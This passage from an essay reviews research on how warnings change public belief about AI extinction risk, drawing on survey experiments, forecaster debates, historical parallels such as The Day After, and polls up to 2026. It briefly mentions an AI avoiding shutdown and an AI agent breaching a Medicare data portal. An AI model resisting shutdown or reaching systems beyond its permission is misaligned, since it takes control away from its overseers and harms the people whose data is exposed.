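- a catastrophe that kills everyone.

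Most people ranked no catastrophe as best, 80% of people dying as worse, and everyone dying as worst. The researchers then asked them which difference was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. With a population of 8 billion, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people, and the larger one kills another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts deaths will therefore say the first difference is greater. Someone who thinks about future generations may disagree, because humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but not from extinction.

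The researchers randomly assigned some participants to read a few sentences asking them to consider the long-term consequences. They told others that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows how many people thought the step from 80% of people dying to everyone dying was the greater one.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
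| Asked to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Told the future would be wonderful | 77% | 67% |

These effects are far larger than those of most messages about AI. They also look more like evidence of reasoning than a simple rise in concern does, because people's answers depended on how good the future would be, which affects how much extinction would destroy. People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were also more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad.

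But the long-term prompt also told participants, just before they answered, that humanity could recover if some people survived but would have no future if nobody did. The experiment shows that many people accept this reasoning once somebody points it out. It doesn't show whether they would remember it a week later or how likely they thought extinction was.

Similarly, when Coleman and colleagues gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, the loss of all human progress was among the three that respondents endorsed most strongly. So people recognise the long-term loss when they see it written down, but most don't seem to consider it when they compare catastrophes unprompted. A survey that lists reasons may therefore overstate how much thought the public has given to extinction.

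The same team tried teaching people to reason about unlikely disasters. Participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how much it matters. For example, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so by this standard it is better than saving one life for certain. Of those trained, 85% solved at least two of three practice problems. The researchers then told them to apply the method to human extinction and compared their answers with those of people without the training.

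The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% in the control group. The two groups gave extinction almost exactly the same priority relative to healthcare, education and other current issues. The lesson may have encouraged people to take more care with small probabilities, or it may simply have prompted them to give small numbers, since one of its examples was an unlikely volcanic eruption. Most participants had learned the method, but a campaigner who judged the lesson by whether estimates went up would have called it a failure.

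### People who know the arguments and still disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people far more time. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records. Over eight weeks they read background material, discussed it online and argued on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

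The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Part of this small change was due to events outside the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

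If a campaign leads governments to act, people who understand the danger should think a catastrophe *less* likely than before. A fall in well-informed people's estimates could then be a sign that the campaign worked.

The two groups stayed this far apart even though, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, each could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in surveys afterwards. This is one of the few checks on whether people understand the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Those who passed it included sceptics who put the risk at about one in a thousand, so people can evidently understand the argument without accepting it.

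The groups agreed about a good deal. Both thought it very likely (about 90%) that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps.

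An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose two people agree that extinction requires five things to happen, and each judges how likely every step is if the previous ones have occurred. One of them gives each step a 75% chance and the other gives each step 25%:

$$0.75^5 \approx 24\% \qquad\qquad 0.25^5 \approx 0.1\%$$

The two people could explain the argument in identical words and still give estimates about as far apart as the two groups' were at the start. A message that moved the second person from 25% to 35% on every step would have changed her view of the whole argument, but her final answer would rise only to about 0.5%, which most surveys would round to 0% or 1%.

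The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried participants gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery in that time. Some sceptics did not find their low estimates reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone can therefore reject a campaign's figure and still want the government to take the danger seriously.

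The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as evidence that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down, would move them more than theory. The attack on Hugging Face had a similar effect on conservatives in the Engagious focus groups. The debate took place in spring 2023, well before that attack, so the sceptics might answer differently today.

In the 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, specialists and skilled forecasters barely persuaded each other, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who ran the tournament, write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. They say it makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views,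 on a question where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, so knowing a subject well does not guarantee knowing what others think about it.

Academic rivals who do research together seem to change their beliefs more. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such a project reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. These are self-reports, which are often unreliable. The scholars also had the advantage that they could often run an experiment on the point in dispute, which nobody can do with human extinction.

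Argument may still change some people's minds about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its participants because they disagreed strongly, and most had thought about the subject for some time. A member of the public who has never heard the argument has less of an existing view to defend, and so may be easier to persuade.

### Deliberative forums

Deliberative polls give ordinary people a shorter version of the same experience. The organisers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced information, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. When the results are compared with those of a control group that doesn't take part, this is one of the best ways to find out what people think after they have considered a subject properly.

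Sveinung Arnesen, James Fishkin and colleagues held a deliberative poll, with a control group, on the use of AI in decision-making. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* reports that participants were more supportive of using AI this way once they knew more about specific uses. Learning about AI does not necessarily make people more worried, and what they learn about it matters. Someone who learns how an algorithm helps officials sort applications has no particular reason to become more or less worried about superintelligence.

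The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed rules for AI in October 2025. They considered proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions, and the organisers compared the results with control groups. The law does not cover generative AI or extinction risk.

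Neither forum can show whether a weekend of discussion would make people more or less worried about extinction. Organisers could find out by holding a forum on that subject. They could also borrow a test from the forecasters' debate and ask every participant, before and after, to summarise the best case for each side. The summaries would show whether participants had learned the arguments, even if their average estimate did not change.

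### How people think it would happen

Researchers know very little about what people picture when they say that AI could cause human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory and Rethink Priorities let people answer in their own words, but they asked which causes of extinction were most likely, so people could answer "AI" or "robots" without describing how anyone would die.

Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction in general and found that people were imagining different things. They were about equally divided between a sudden end and a gradual one, although most assumed a catastrophe that involved great suffering and killed everybody. Their views on AI in particular may be at least as varied. These invented answers show why that would matter:

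| "How could AI cause human extinction?" | A policy this person might want |
|---|---|
| "Robots will turn on us, like in the films." | A ban on armed robots |
| "A terrorist will use it to make a virus." | Checks on who can use powerful systems |
| "Everyone will lose their jobs and society will collapse." | Protection for workers |
| "It will pursue a goal nobody quite intended and stop people from switching it off." | A halt to superintelligence |

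All four people might put the chance at 10% and raise their estimates to 15% after a warning, and a survey would record the same change in belief for each. Only the last person gives the argument that MIRI and ControlAI want the public to hear, and even she leaves out how the system would become powerful enough to resist. The person worried about a virus has a sensible concern about misuse, but halting the development of superintelligence would not necessarily address it.

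Apparently nobody has tested whether people can explain the danger from AI better after a warning than before it. Alexander came closest, but only asked blog readers to rate how likely each step in the argument was. We therefore don't know whether any of the large AI campaigns has improved public understanding.

An inexpensive experiment could give a first answer. Researchers could show MIRI's film to a few hundred people and something unrelated to a few hundred others, then ask both groups to explain in a paragraph how AI could kill everyone. The explanations would also show whether viewers fill in what the film leaves out, as Caleb Biddulph expected they would.

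## What earlier warnings about nuclear war and climate did

Several older warnings about the atomic bomb, nuclear war and climate change reached tens of millions of people. Researchers know more about such warnings than about AI films because they surveyed large audiences at the time.

### The atomic bomb in 1946

In July 1946, less than a year after destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States exploded two atomic bombs among target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Researchers surveyed the American public in June, before the tests, and again in August. Eberhart (1947) reported the main findings in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Cottrell and Eberhart's book *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* followed in 1948.

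By August, 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb, including people who had never heard of the United Nations. Nearly everyone thought it was terribly destructive. Yet half said they were not worried about it at all, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Of those who weren't worried, only one in seven explained this by saying that the bomb posed no real threat, for example because other countries could never build one. The others mostly said they couldn't do anything about it or had their own affairs to think about. One of them said, "I let the government worry about it." Some took comfort from the bomb's power, reasoning that no government would dare to start a war in which it might be used.

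People had also picked up facts without using them. Very few thought other countries would need ten years or more to get the bomb, or would never get it. But the public overwhelmingly opposed putting the bomb under United Nations control, mostly because people thought this meant giving away a secret. Many opponents had just told interviewers that other countries would have the bomb fairly soon, and did not notice that this made the secret less valuable. They would have failed Yankelovich's test of whether a person's answers fit together.

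A third of the public could not name even a general purpose for the United Nations, such as working for peace. The campaign that began in Cincinnati the following year tried to fix this, but it reached few of the people who needed it.

The Bikini tests did little to change how people saw the atomic bomb. Many were surprised that the bombs had not sunk more ships, but they still thought of the atomic bomb as a weapon in a class of its own. Only a third remembered seeing any film of the bomb. Those who did often said film had given them the best idea of its destructiveness, but hardly any had got most of their information from it.

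Opinion did change over a longer period. Gallup asked whether it was a good or bad thing that scientists had developed the bomb. The share who said "bad" rose from 17% in 1945 to 38% in 1947, then fell to 29% in 1949. These changes are much larger than those most single messages produce, but too much else happened in those years to attribute them to the scientists' public warnings.

### The Day After

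On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about how a nuclear attack on the United States affects ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it, according to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's public reception. No AI campaign has come close to reaching that many people with one message in one evening.

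Activists who wanted a "nuclear freeze", a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties and vigils around the broadcast of *The Day After*. Supporters of nuclear deterrence feared that viewers would panic and demand disarmament. Both sides expected the film to have a powerful effect, and people still often say that it did. Physicians for Social Responsibility credits it with "a major role in shaping American public opinion about nuclear weapons" in *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after “The Day After”* (2018). The group had promoted its own cause around the film in 1983, when its members appeared on over 150 television programmes.

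To test this, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. The two groups held much the same views on defence and nuclear war. The only surprise was slightly higher support after the film for President Reagan, whose policies the activists had hoped to discredit.

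The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed dozens of studies of the film in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986). Researchers had questioned national samples, local samples and students, at times that ranged from minutes to months after the broadcast. Their results depended on what they asked about:

| Outcome | What happened after the film |
|---|---|
| Thinking about nuclear war | Rose among viewers and non-viewers, then faded after several weeks |
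| Expectations of food, medical care and survival after an attack | Became bleaker |
| Worry and hopelessness | Rose in some studies, for at least a couple of weeks |
| Contact with anti-nuclear groups | Rose, mostly from people who wanted information |
| Views on arms control and defence spending | No measurable change |

The changes in what people expected after an attack matter because the film was mainly about the aftermath. In a study by Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, viewers became more pessimistic about shelters, social order and the chance of rebuilding the country. They had learned something about the consequences of nuclear war, or had at least accepted the film's picture of them. Feldman and Sigelman also found that less-educated viewers became more worried and thought about the issue more than other viewers did.

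Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, objected that pollsters had missed much of the film's effect by concentrating on government policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. After the broadcast, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and were less keen to survive one. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent one. Even so, more of them intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film.

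Two of their findings are uncertain. They report changes in people's estimates of the probability of war and in their sense of political influence, while Fiske found no effect on either across the studies in her review. Many of the changes also occurred in people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the publicity affected everyone, which is plausible after weeks of magazine covers and television debates. But arms talks between the superpowers were breaking down that autumn, which could have made people gloomier even without the film. When most of a country watches or hears about the same programme, researchers have no unexposed group for comparison.

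### Why policy views stayed the same

The film could not have increased support for a freeze by much. Fiske reports that 77% of Americans already favoured one if the Soviet Union froze its weapons too. A warning about AI may be able to change policy views more, although large majorities already support some regulation.

The film also showed why nuclear war would be terrible but not how to prevent it, so viewers could accept everything in it and still disagree about what to do. Right after the broadcast, ABC interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz, who said the film showed why the United States had a policy of deterrence. Overpeck describes a news programme that followed two families, the Bartons, who supported a freeze, and the Levys, who opposed it. The Bartons hoped the film would shake people out of their complacency and the Levys dismissed it as propaganda, but neither family changed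 its mind.

rcc's complaint about MIRI's film was similar: the emotion went into showing that extinction would be bad, which hardly anyone doubts. The two films have different gaps, though. Viewers in 1983 knew what a nuclear weapon was and who had them, so they mainly lacked a reason to prefer one policy to another. Many people who see a warning about superintelligence also need to know how the harm would come about.

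Another campaign had reached the public three weeks before *The Day After*. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues had calculated that a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) describes how Sagan hired a public relations firm and announced the theory in *Parade*, a magazine with about 80 million readers, before a scientific journal had published it. He asked readers to write to the American and Soviet leaders.

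According to Powell, surveys show that the feeling that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982 and was already declining by the end of 1983. If vivid warnings make a danger feel closer, that feeling should have risen then. The two campaigns may have slowed the decline, but they did not create the fear.

Powell also draws on a study of American high-school students that distinguished concern about nuclear war from despair. Students who often worried about it tended to be more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics. Students who expected annihilation and doubted that humanity would survive tended to be less interested. The study can't show that despair made them withdraw, since unhappy teenagers may be more inclined both to despair and to avoid politics. But it suggests that a campaigner who measures only "worry about AI" could be counting together people who are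 about to write to their representative and people who have given up.

According to Fiske's review, anti-nuclear activists thought about nuclear war much more often than other people did, and they also believed that citizens could prevent it. A warning that increases attention but weakens that belief could therefore make activism less likely.

### One viewer in the White House

The claim that *The Day After* changed history usually rests on its effect on Ronald Reagan, who saw it before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective and left me greatly depressed", as quoted in Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*. David Craig, who wrote a book arguing that the film helped end the Cold War, discusses the film's aims in GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023).

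Reagan was certainly moved, but he wrote in the same diary entry that he wanted a strong deterrent so that there would never be a nuclear war. Overpeck finds no immediate change in his foreign policy. Reagan went ahead with placing new missiles in Europe and sped up research on a defence against Soviet missiles. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to abolish the class of missiles he had placed in Europe, but that was four years after the film, and the Soviet Union had a new leader by then.

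A film could matter a great deal by influencing one president, even if it affected nobody else. MIRI was hoping for something similar when it cited members of Congress who said its book had affected their thinking. Surveys of the public cannot test such a claim, because it is about particular people.

### The Day After Tomorrow

20th Century Fox's disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, is a closer parallel with AI because nobody in the audience had lived through anything like the catastrophe it shows. In the film, global warming shuts down the ocean circulation that carries heat into the North Atlantic, and much of the Northern Hemisphere freezes within days.

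*The Day After Tomorrow* combined a real scientific question with a good deal of nonsense. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *What's After The Day After Tomorrow* explains that scientists were investigating whether the region around the North Atlantic might cool over a decade or so, which would not cause a global ice age. A viewer who believed everything in the film would have been badly misinformed.

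Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change at Yale, surveyed Americans before the film *The Day After Tomorrow* came out and again several weeks into its cinema run. In an essay of the same title, he reports that 83% of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. Viewers were also more willing to support climate policies and more likely to believe that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or bring on a new ice age.

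Leiserowitz takes this as proof that a film can affect large numbers of people, but the effect on their beliefs was not clearly an improvement. Many Americans had imagined climate change as slow and steady. Learning that it could be abrupt made their picture more accurate, while coming to believe that it could bring an ice age like the one in the film made it less accurate. A survey that measured only concern would have counted both changes as successes.

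The viewers had chosen to see the film, though. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences, but people who already worried about the climate may still have been more likely to go.

Two European teams avoided this problem by questioning the same filmgoers before and after the film, and their results complicate the American ones. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come*, surveyed 301 people at a cinema in Norwich, England. Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, questioned 1,118 in six German cities.

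| | Comparison | Concern or willingness to act | How likely people thought it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Viewers and non-viewers | 83% of viewers concerned, 72% of non-viewers | Viewers likelier to think warming could cause an ice age |
| Britain | Same people before and after | Concern up from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 | Down from 5.55 to 5.32 on a scale from 1 to 8 |
| Germany | Same people before and after | Willingness to act up | Perceived probability of climate change down |

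In Britain, concern rose by about 0.21 standard deviations, while people's belief that they would experience sudden climate change in their lifetimes fell by about 0.13. The film seems to have made the danger more upsetting but less believable. Lowe and colleagues suggest that viewers found the events so extreme that they treated them as science fiction. Reusswig and colleagues point out that the film showed sudden cold, whereas Germans had learned to expect gradual warming from climate change.

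The American and European results may both be right. A person can decide that an ice age is possible, which is roughly what the American question asked, and still think it very unlikely in her lifetime.

The British survey came close to testing understanding when it asked viewers what had caused the sudden change in the film. While 83% correctly chose fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic, only 30% chose the build-up of greenhouse gases, even though people could give more than one answer. Another 16% chose damage to the ozone layer. Most viewers had traced the change to melting ice but not to greenhouse gases. Viewers of a film about AI could likewise give correct answers about what happened in it with no idea why it might happen.

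Lowe and colleagues also found that viewers became more concerned about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which the film was not about. The film may have made viewers more uneasy about the environment in general rather than changing their view of the climate.

A month later, 11 of the British filmgoers came to discussion groups. Several said the film had made them think, but one added that the feelings faded once everyday life took over. Another was frustrated that he couldn't tell which parts were true, and said the film would have affected him more if he had known how scientific it was. A few participants were recycling more. Eleven volunteers can't show how the rest of the audience felt, but their accounts fit the fading effects that researchers have measured elsewhere.

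The film did lead some people to look for facts. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart tracked visits to six websites about global warming and found that traffic was higher from 10 days before the release until 19 days after it. Organisations that waited until release day to publish their pages missed the first week of interest. The finding is encouraging for campaigners who think they can get people's attention first and give them reasons later, though website visits do not show what share of the audience looked for information. MIRI tried to serve the same kind of curiosity with its questions and answers for people who had seen *The AI Doc*.

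### An Inconvenient Truth

The documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) took the opposite approach, presenting evidence and an argument. It is largely a lecture on climate change by Al Gore, the former American vice-president. According to The Conversation's *Ten years on how Al Gore's An Inconvenient Truth made its mark*, surveys of moviegoers and students found that people who watched it knew more about the causes of global warming and were more willing to reduce their own emissions. A follow-up a month later found that participants' behaviour had changed little.

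This gap matters for studies of AI warnings because most of them have measured intentions at best. Johanna's readers said they would look for more information in the next six months, and Seismic's respondents picked the message they thought would be most likely to make them act. People who said much the same thing after *An Inconvenient Truth* mostly didn't follow through.

The Conversation also describes a study that found a 50% increase in purchases of voluntary carbon offsets, which pay for emissions cuts elsewhere, in areas where cinemas had shown the film. These purchases are better evidence than questionnaire answers because people spent their own money. But few people buy offsets, so a 50% increase may involve only a small number of buyers, and there was little sign that the new buyers bought again a year later.

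The studies tested the documentary and the disaster film differently, so they can't show whether the documentary taught people while the disaster film only frightened them. Leiserowitz argues in Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate* that *The Day After Tomorrow* had the bigger total effect on American opinion because so many more people saw it. His argument, which is also the case for reach in AI campaigns, depends on treating it as a gain when a viewer came to expect an ice age.

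### Does a warning need living memory?

Trippenbach and colleagues at Seismic think these cases tell us little about AI. They believe *The Day After* changed opinion and policy because nuclear war was not really abstract in 1983. Bombs had destroyed two cities, and schoolchildren knew the pictures. Millions of people also remembered the Second World War and its burned-out cities across Europe and Asia. Nobody has any such memory of an AI takeover, so they expect that a film about one would not have the same effect.

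The first problem with using living memory to explain the success of earlier warnings is that there was not much success. *The Day After* got people's attention and made their picture of nuclear war grimmer, but researchers could not find a change in their policy views.

The 1946 surveys also fit this argument poorly. Memories of the war, and of Hiroshima in particular, were freshest then, yet half of Americans weren't worried. Few Americans had lived through the bombing of a city, but that was also true of the 1983 American audience that Trippenbach and colleagues need to explain.

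Fiske reports that young people and people with little political experience were especially likely to say they had learned a lot from the film. If the film was powerful because viewers remembered the war, it should have affected older viewers most, since anyone under 38 in November 1983 was born after the war ended. Fiske's finding is only weak evidence against that explanation, because people who know less have more to learn, and they can say they learned something without having been persuaded.

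*The Day After Tomorrow* is a more direct test, since its danger was unfamiliar to everyone. It still raised concern in Britain and willingness to act in Germany, so those effects do not require living memory. But people in both countries came to think the danger less likely, as Trippenbach and colleagues would predict for a disaster that nobody can connect to experience. Perhaps familiarity affects how believable a danger seems more than how upsetting it is.

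The film's inaccuracy could also explain the fall. It showed a wave swallowing Manhattan and people freezing in seconds, so viewers had good reason to doubt it. *The Day After* showed existing weapons doing roughly what they would do. We can't tell from these two films whether audiences respond to familiarity or to realism, because the familiar danger was also the one filmed realistically. The distinction matters for films about AI risk, which can't give audiences a memory of the danger but can be made more realistic by leaving out killer robots. The Engagious focus groups offer some reason to try realism, since conservatives in them responded to a true story.

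People in 1983 also had evidence of the danger that did not depend on memory, because two governments were openly building nuclear missiles and pointing them at each other. AI companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, but people disagree about whether it would be dangerous. For that reason alone, a film about AI has more to explain than *The Day After* did.

The audiences of these films differ from the general public, which limits any comparison. In Norwich, only 5% of filmgoers said they came because they were interested in climate or environmental films, while 74% came because they liked the trailer. A Hollywood film can therefore reach people with no prior interest in its subject. The audience for a documentary or book about AI risk is probably more like the one at Harvard, which was unusually worried before the event.

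A lottery would solve part of this problem. When Yudkowsky and Soares gave away 1,000 electronic copies of their book, they could have invited 2,000 people to apply, given copies to a random half, and asked all of them a month later how AI could cause human extinction. Both halves would have been equally curious at the start, so a difference in their explanations would have shown what the people offered the book learned from it.

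## Whether campaigns explain the rise in worry about AI

In September 2026, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Campaigners had been warning about this for several years, but one poll can't show whether belief in the risk rose during that time. Pollsters who have asked the same question repeatedly found that general worry about AI jumped in 2023, before the largest campaigns began, and then barely changed until at least June 2026.

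### What the repeated polls show

Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results up to June 2026. The polling company YouGov has asked how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth", which is closer to the campaigners' message. It put this question to over 20,000 Americans in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023), and YouGov (2025) reports two later results. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives a figure for the same wording in late 2024.

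| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | – | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (November–December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |
| Expect AI's effects on society to be negative | – | – | 34% (December) | 40% (March), 47% (June) | 46% (March–April) |

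The jump from 38% to 52% happened between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023, according to the survey dates listed by Pew Research Center (2026). ControlAI's work with video creators began in December 2024, MIRI's book came out in September 2025 and the Future of Life Institute's advertisements started in February 2026, so none of them can have caused it. While these campaigns were running, Pew's figure rose by two points at most.

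The total stayed steady, but the shares within age groups changed. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%.

Fear of extinction, by contrast, was lower in late 2024 than in April 2023, and by June 2025 it had only returned to the level that YouGov (2023) found in November 2023. More recently, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

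Coppock found that people of different parties respond similarly to the same information. If that applies here, a campaign that persuaded people should have raised worry among both liberals and conservatives. Perhaps campaigns did, and conservatives became less worried again because President Trump dismissed the danger. Or perhaps liberals came to distrust AI because they distrust the president who promotes it. Either way, party politics probably explains some of the trend. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk.

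Most of the striking numbers from 2026 come from questions that nobody had asked in the same form before. In early June, 27% of voters in a poll by the magazine *The Argument* said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In mid-September, 63% in a Politico poll rated the risk as at least moderate, including 26% who called it moderate, 20% who called it significant and 17% who said "almost certain". At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". These figures can't show that fear almost tripled in four months, because it takes much less worry to be "somewhat concerned" about a possible threat than to call extinction likely. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes the Politico poll, but its figures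 are about how big people thought the risk was, and someone can think a risk is moderate without being terrified.

Worry about AI probably rose in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a survey taken from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar change in Britain after that month's warnings. But Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. If September's news frightened people, it did not make them much more pessimistic about AI in their daily lives.

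### Why worried people put other issues first

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 6% of the 3,008 voters in the June poll listed AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, including 25% who did not list AI. About 7% of those who thought extinction likely therefore listed AI (2 points out of 27), compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else (4 points out of 73). Given rounding, these rates could be the same. Believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue.

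It is too strong to say that these voters don't care about AI. The poll allowed only two issues, and a person who can't pay the rent may list prices and healthcare while being sincerely afraid of AI. Her fear also won't help her decide how to vote if she expects the catastrophe in 50 years or sees no difference between the candidates on AI. The Americans who told interviewers in 1946 that they let the government worry about the atomic bomb had a similar attitude. Some people who tick "likely" have probably never thought about the question before, so their answer is unconnected to their other political views.

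Salience may have risen since June, but the October polls don't show whether it has. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% hold that view. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters also want new regulations. A voter could hold both views and still rank AI tenth among issues. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary that its respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant potentially falling behind other countries.

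### Rival explanations

Pew's figures jumped between December 2022 and its next survey in August 2023. The December survey took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people had used it. By August, millions had used it, and the public had also heard about an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Campaigners organised both, so inexpensive campaigns may have contributed to the jump, although the paid campaigns came too late to do so.

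Pew Research Center (2023) found that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose by only 7 points over those months, to 33%. Even if all the newly informed people had switched to being mainly concerned, they would account for at most half of the 14-point rise in concern. Concern also rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot. Many people who were already familiar with AI therefore seem to have changed their minds about it.

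It is less clear that the statement on extinction risk made people fear extinction. It came out at the end of May 2023, between YouGov's April and November surveys, and concern about AI ending the human race was slightly lower in November. In Britain, YouGov had been asking about threats to human survival for six years when it found a sudden 10-point rise in the share of people naming AI as a top threat (YouGov, 2023). YouGov links the rise to ChatGPT as well as to the statement, and the trend alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

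Searches also indicate what caught the public's interest. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, then rose suddenly when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including the death of Adam Raine. The suddenness and timing of the rise are good evidence that these stories made people look for information about regulation.

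The search data are weaker evidence that the extinction warnings went unnoticed. Someone who heard about the statement might have searched for "AI risk" or the name of a scientist who signed it. Search indexes also often show each term relative to its own peak, so "near zero" can mean small compared with a later spike. The suicide stories prompted many searches, but Pew's figure barely changed, from 50% two months before them to 52% ten months after.

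People's own experience of AI may also explain some of the rise in worry. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about half of American adults now use chatbots, substantially more than in mid-2024. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally worried about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so the frequent users were not simply more anxious in general. People who see chatbots improve every few months may find it easier to imagine one smarter than humans.

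If using AI made people worried, concern should have grown as use spread, but Pew found almost no growth between 2024 and June 2026. Regular users are also more hopeful in other ways. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, and 27% expected it to be bad. The frequent users of 2023 may have been unusually interested in AI and had read about its dangers.

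Fear about jobs has grown while general concern about AI has stayed flat. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%, which could help explain why they have become more worried about AI overall. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers fear technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. But the share of workers who told YouGov they were concerned that AI would eliminate their job or reduce their hours or pay barely changed, from 35% in 2023 to 36% this spring (YouGov, 2026).

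Campaigns could also explain young people's worry, since ControlAI sponsors YouTube creators and the Future of Life Institute's advertisements were about work. To choose between the explanations, a researcher would need to know which young people had seen the videos and which had trouble finding a job.

The incidents of 2026 pose a different difficulty because an event can change opinion only once people hear about it. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to the technology publication Information Age, so the breach could not have changed public opinion in June. In the summer, most participants in the Engagious focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face attack, which had already happened.

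Several events then happened close together. In the second week of September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the leading companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Politico's pollsters surveyed people from 13 to 15 September. On 16 September, Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) reported a warning from the Future of Life Institute's chief executive that machines could end up running civilisation.

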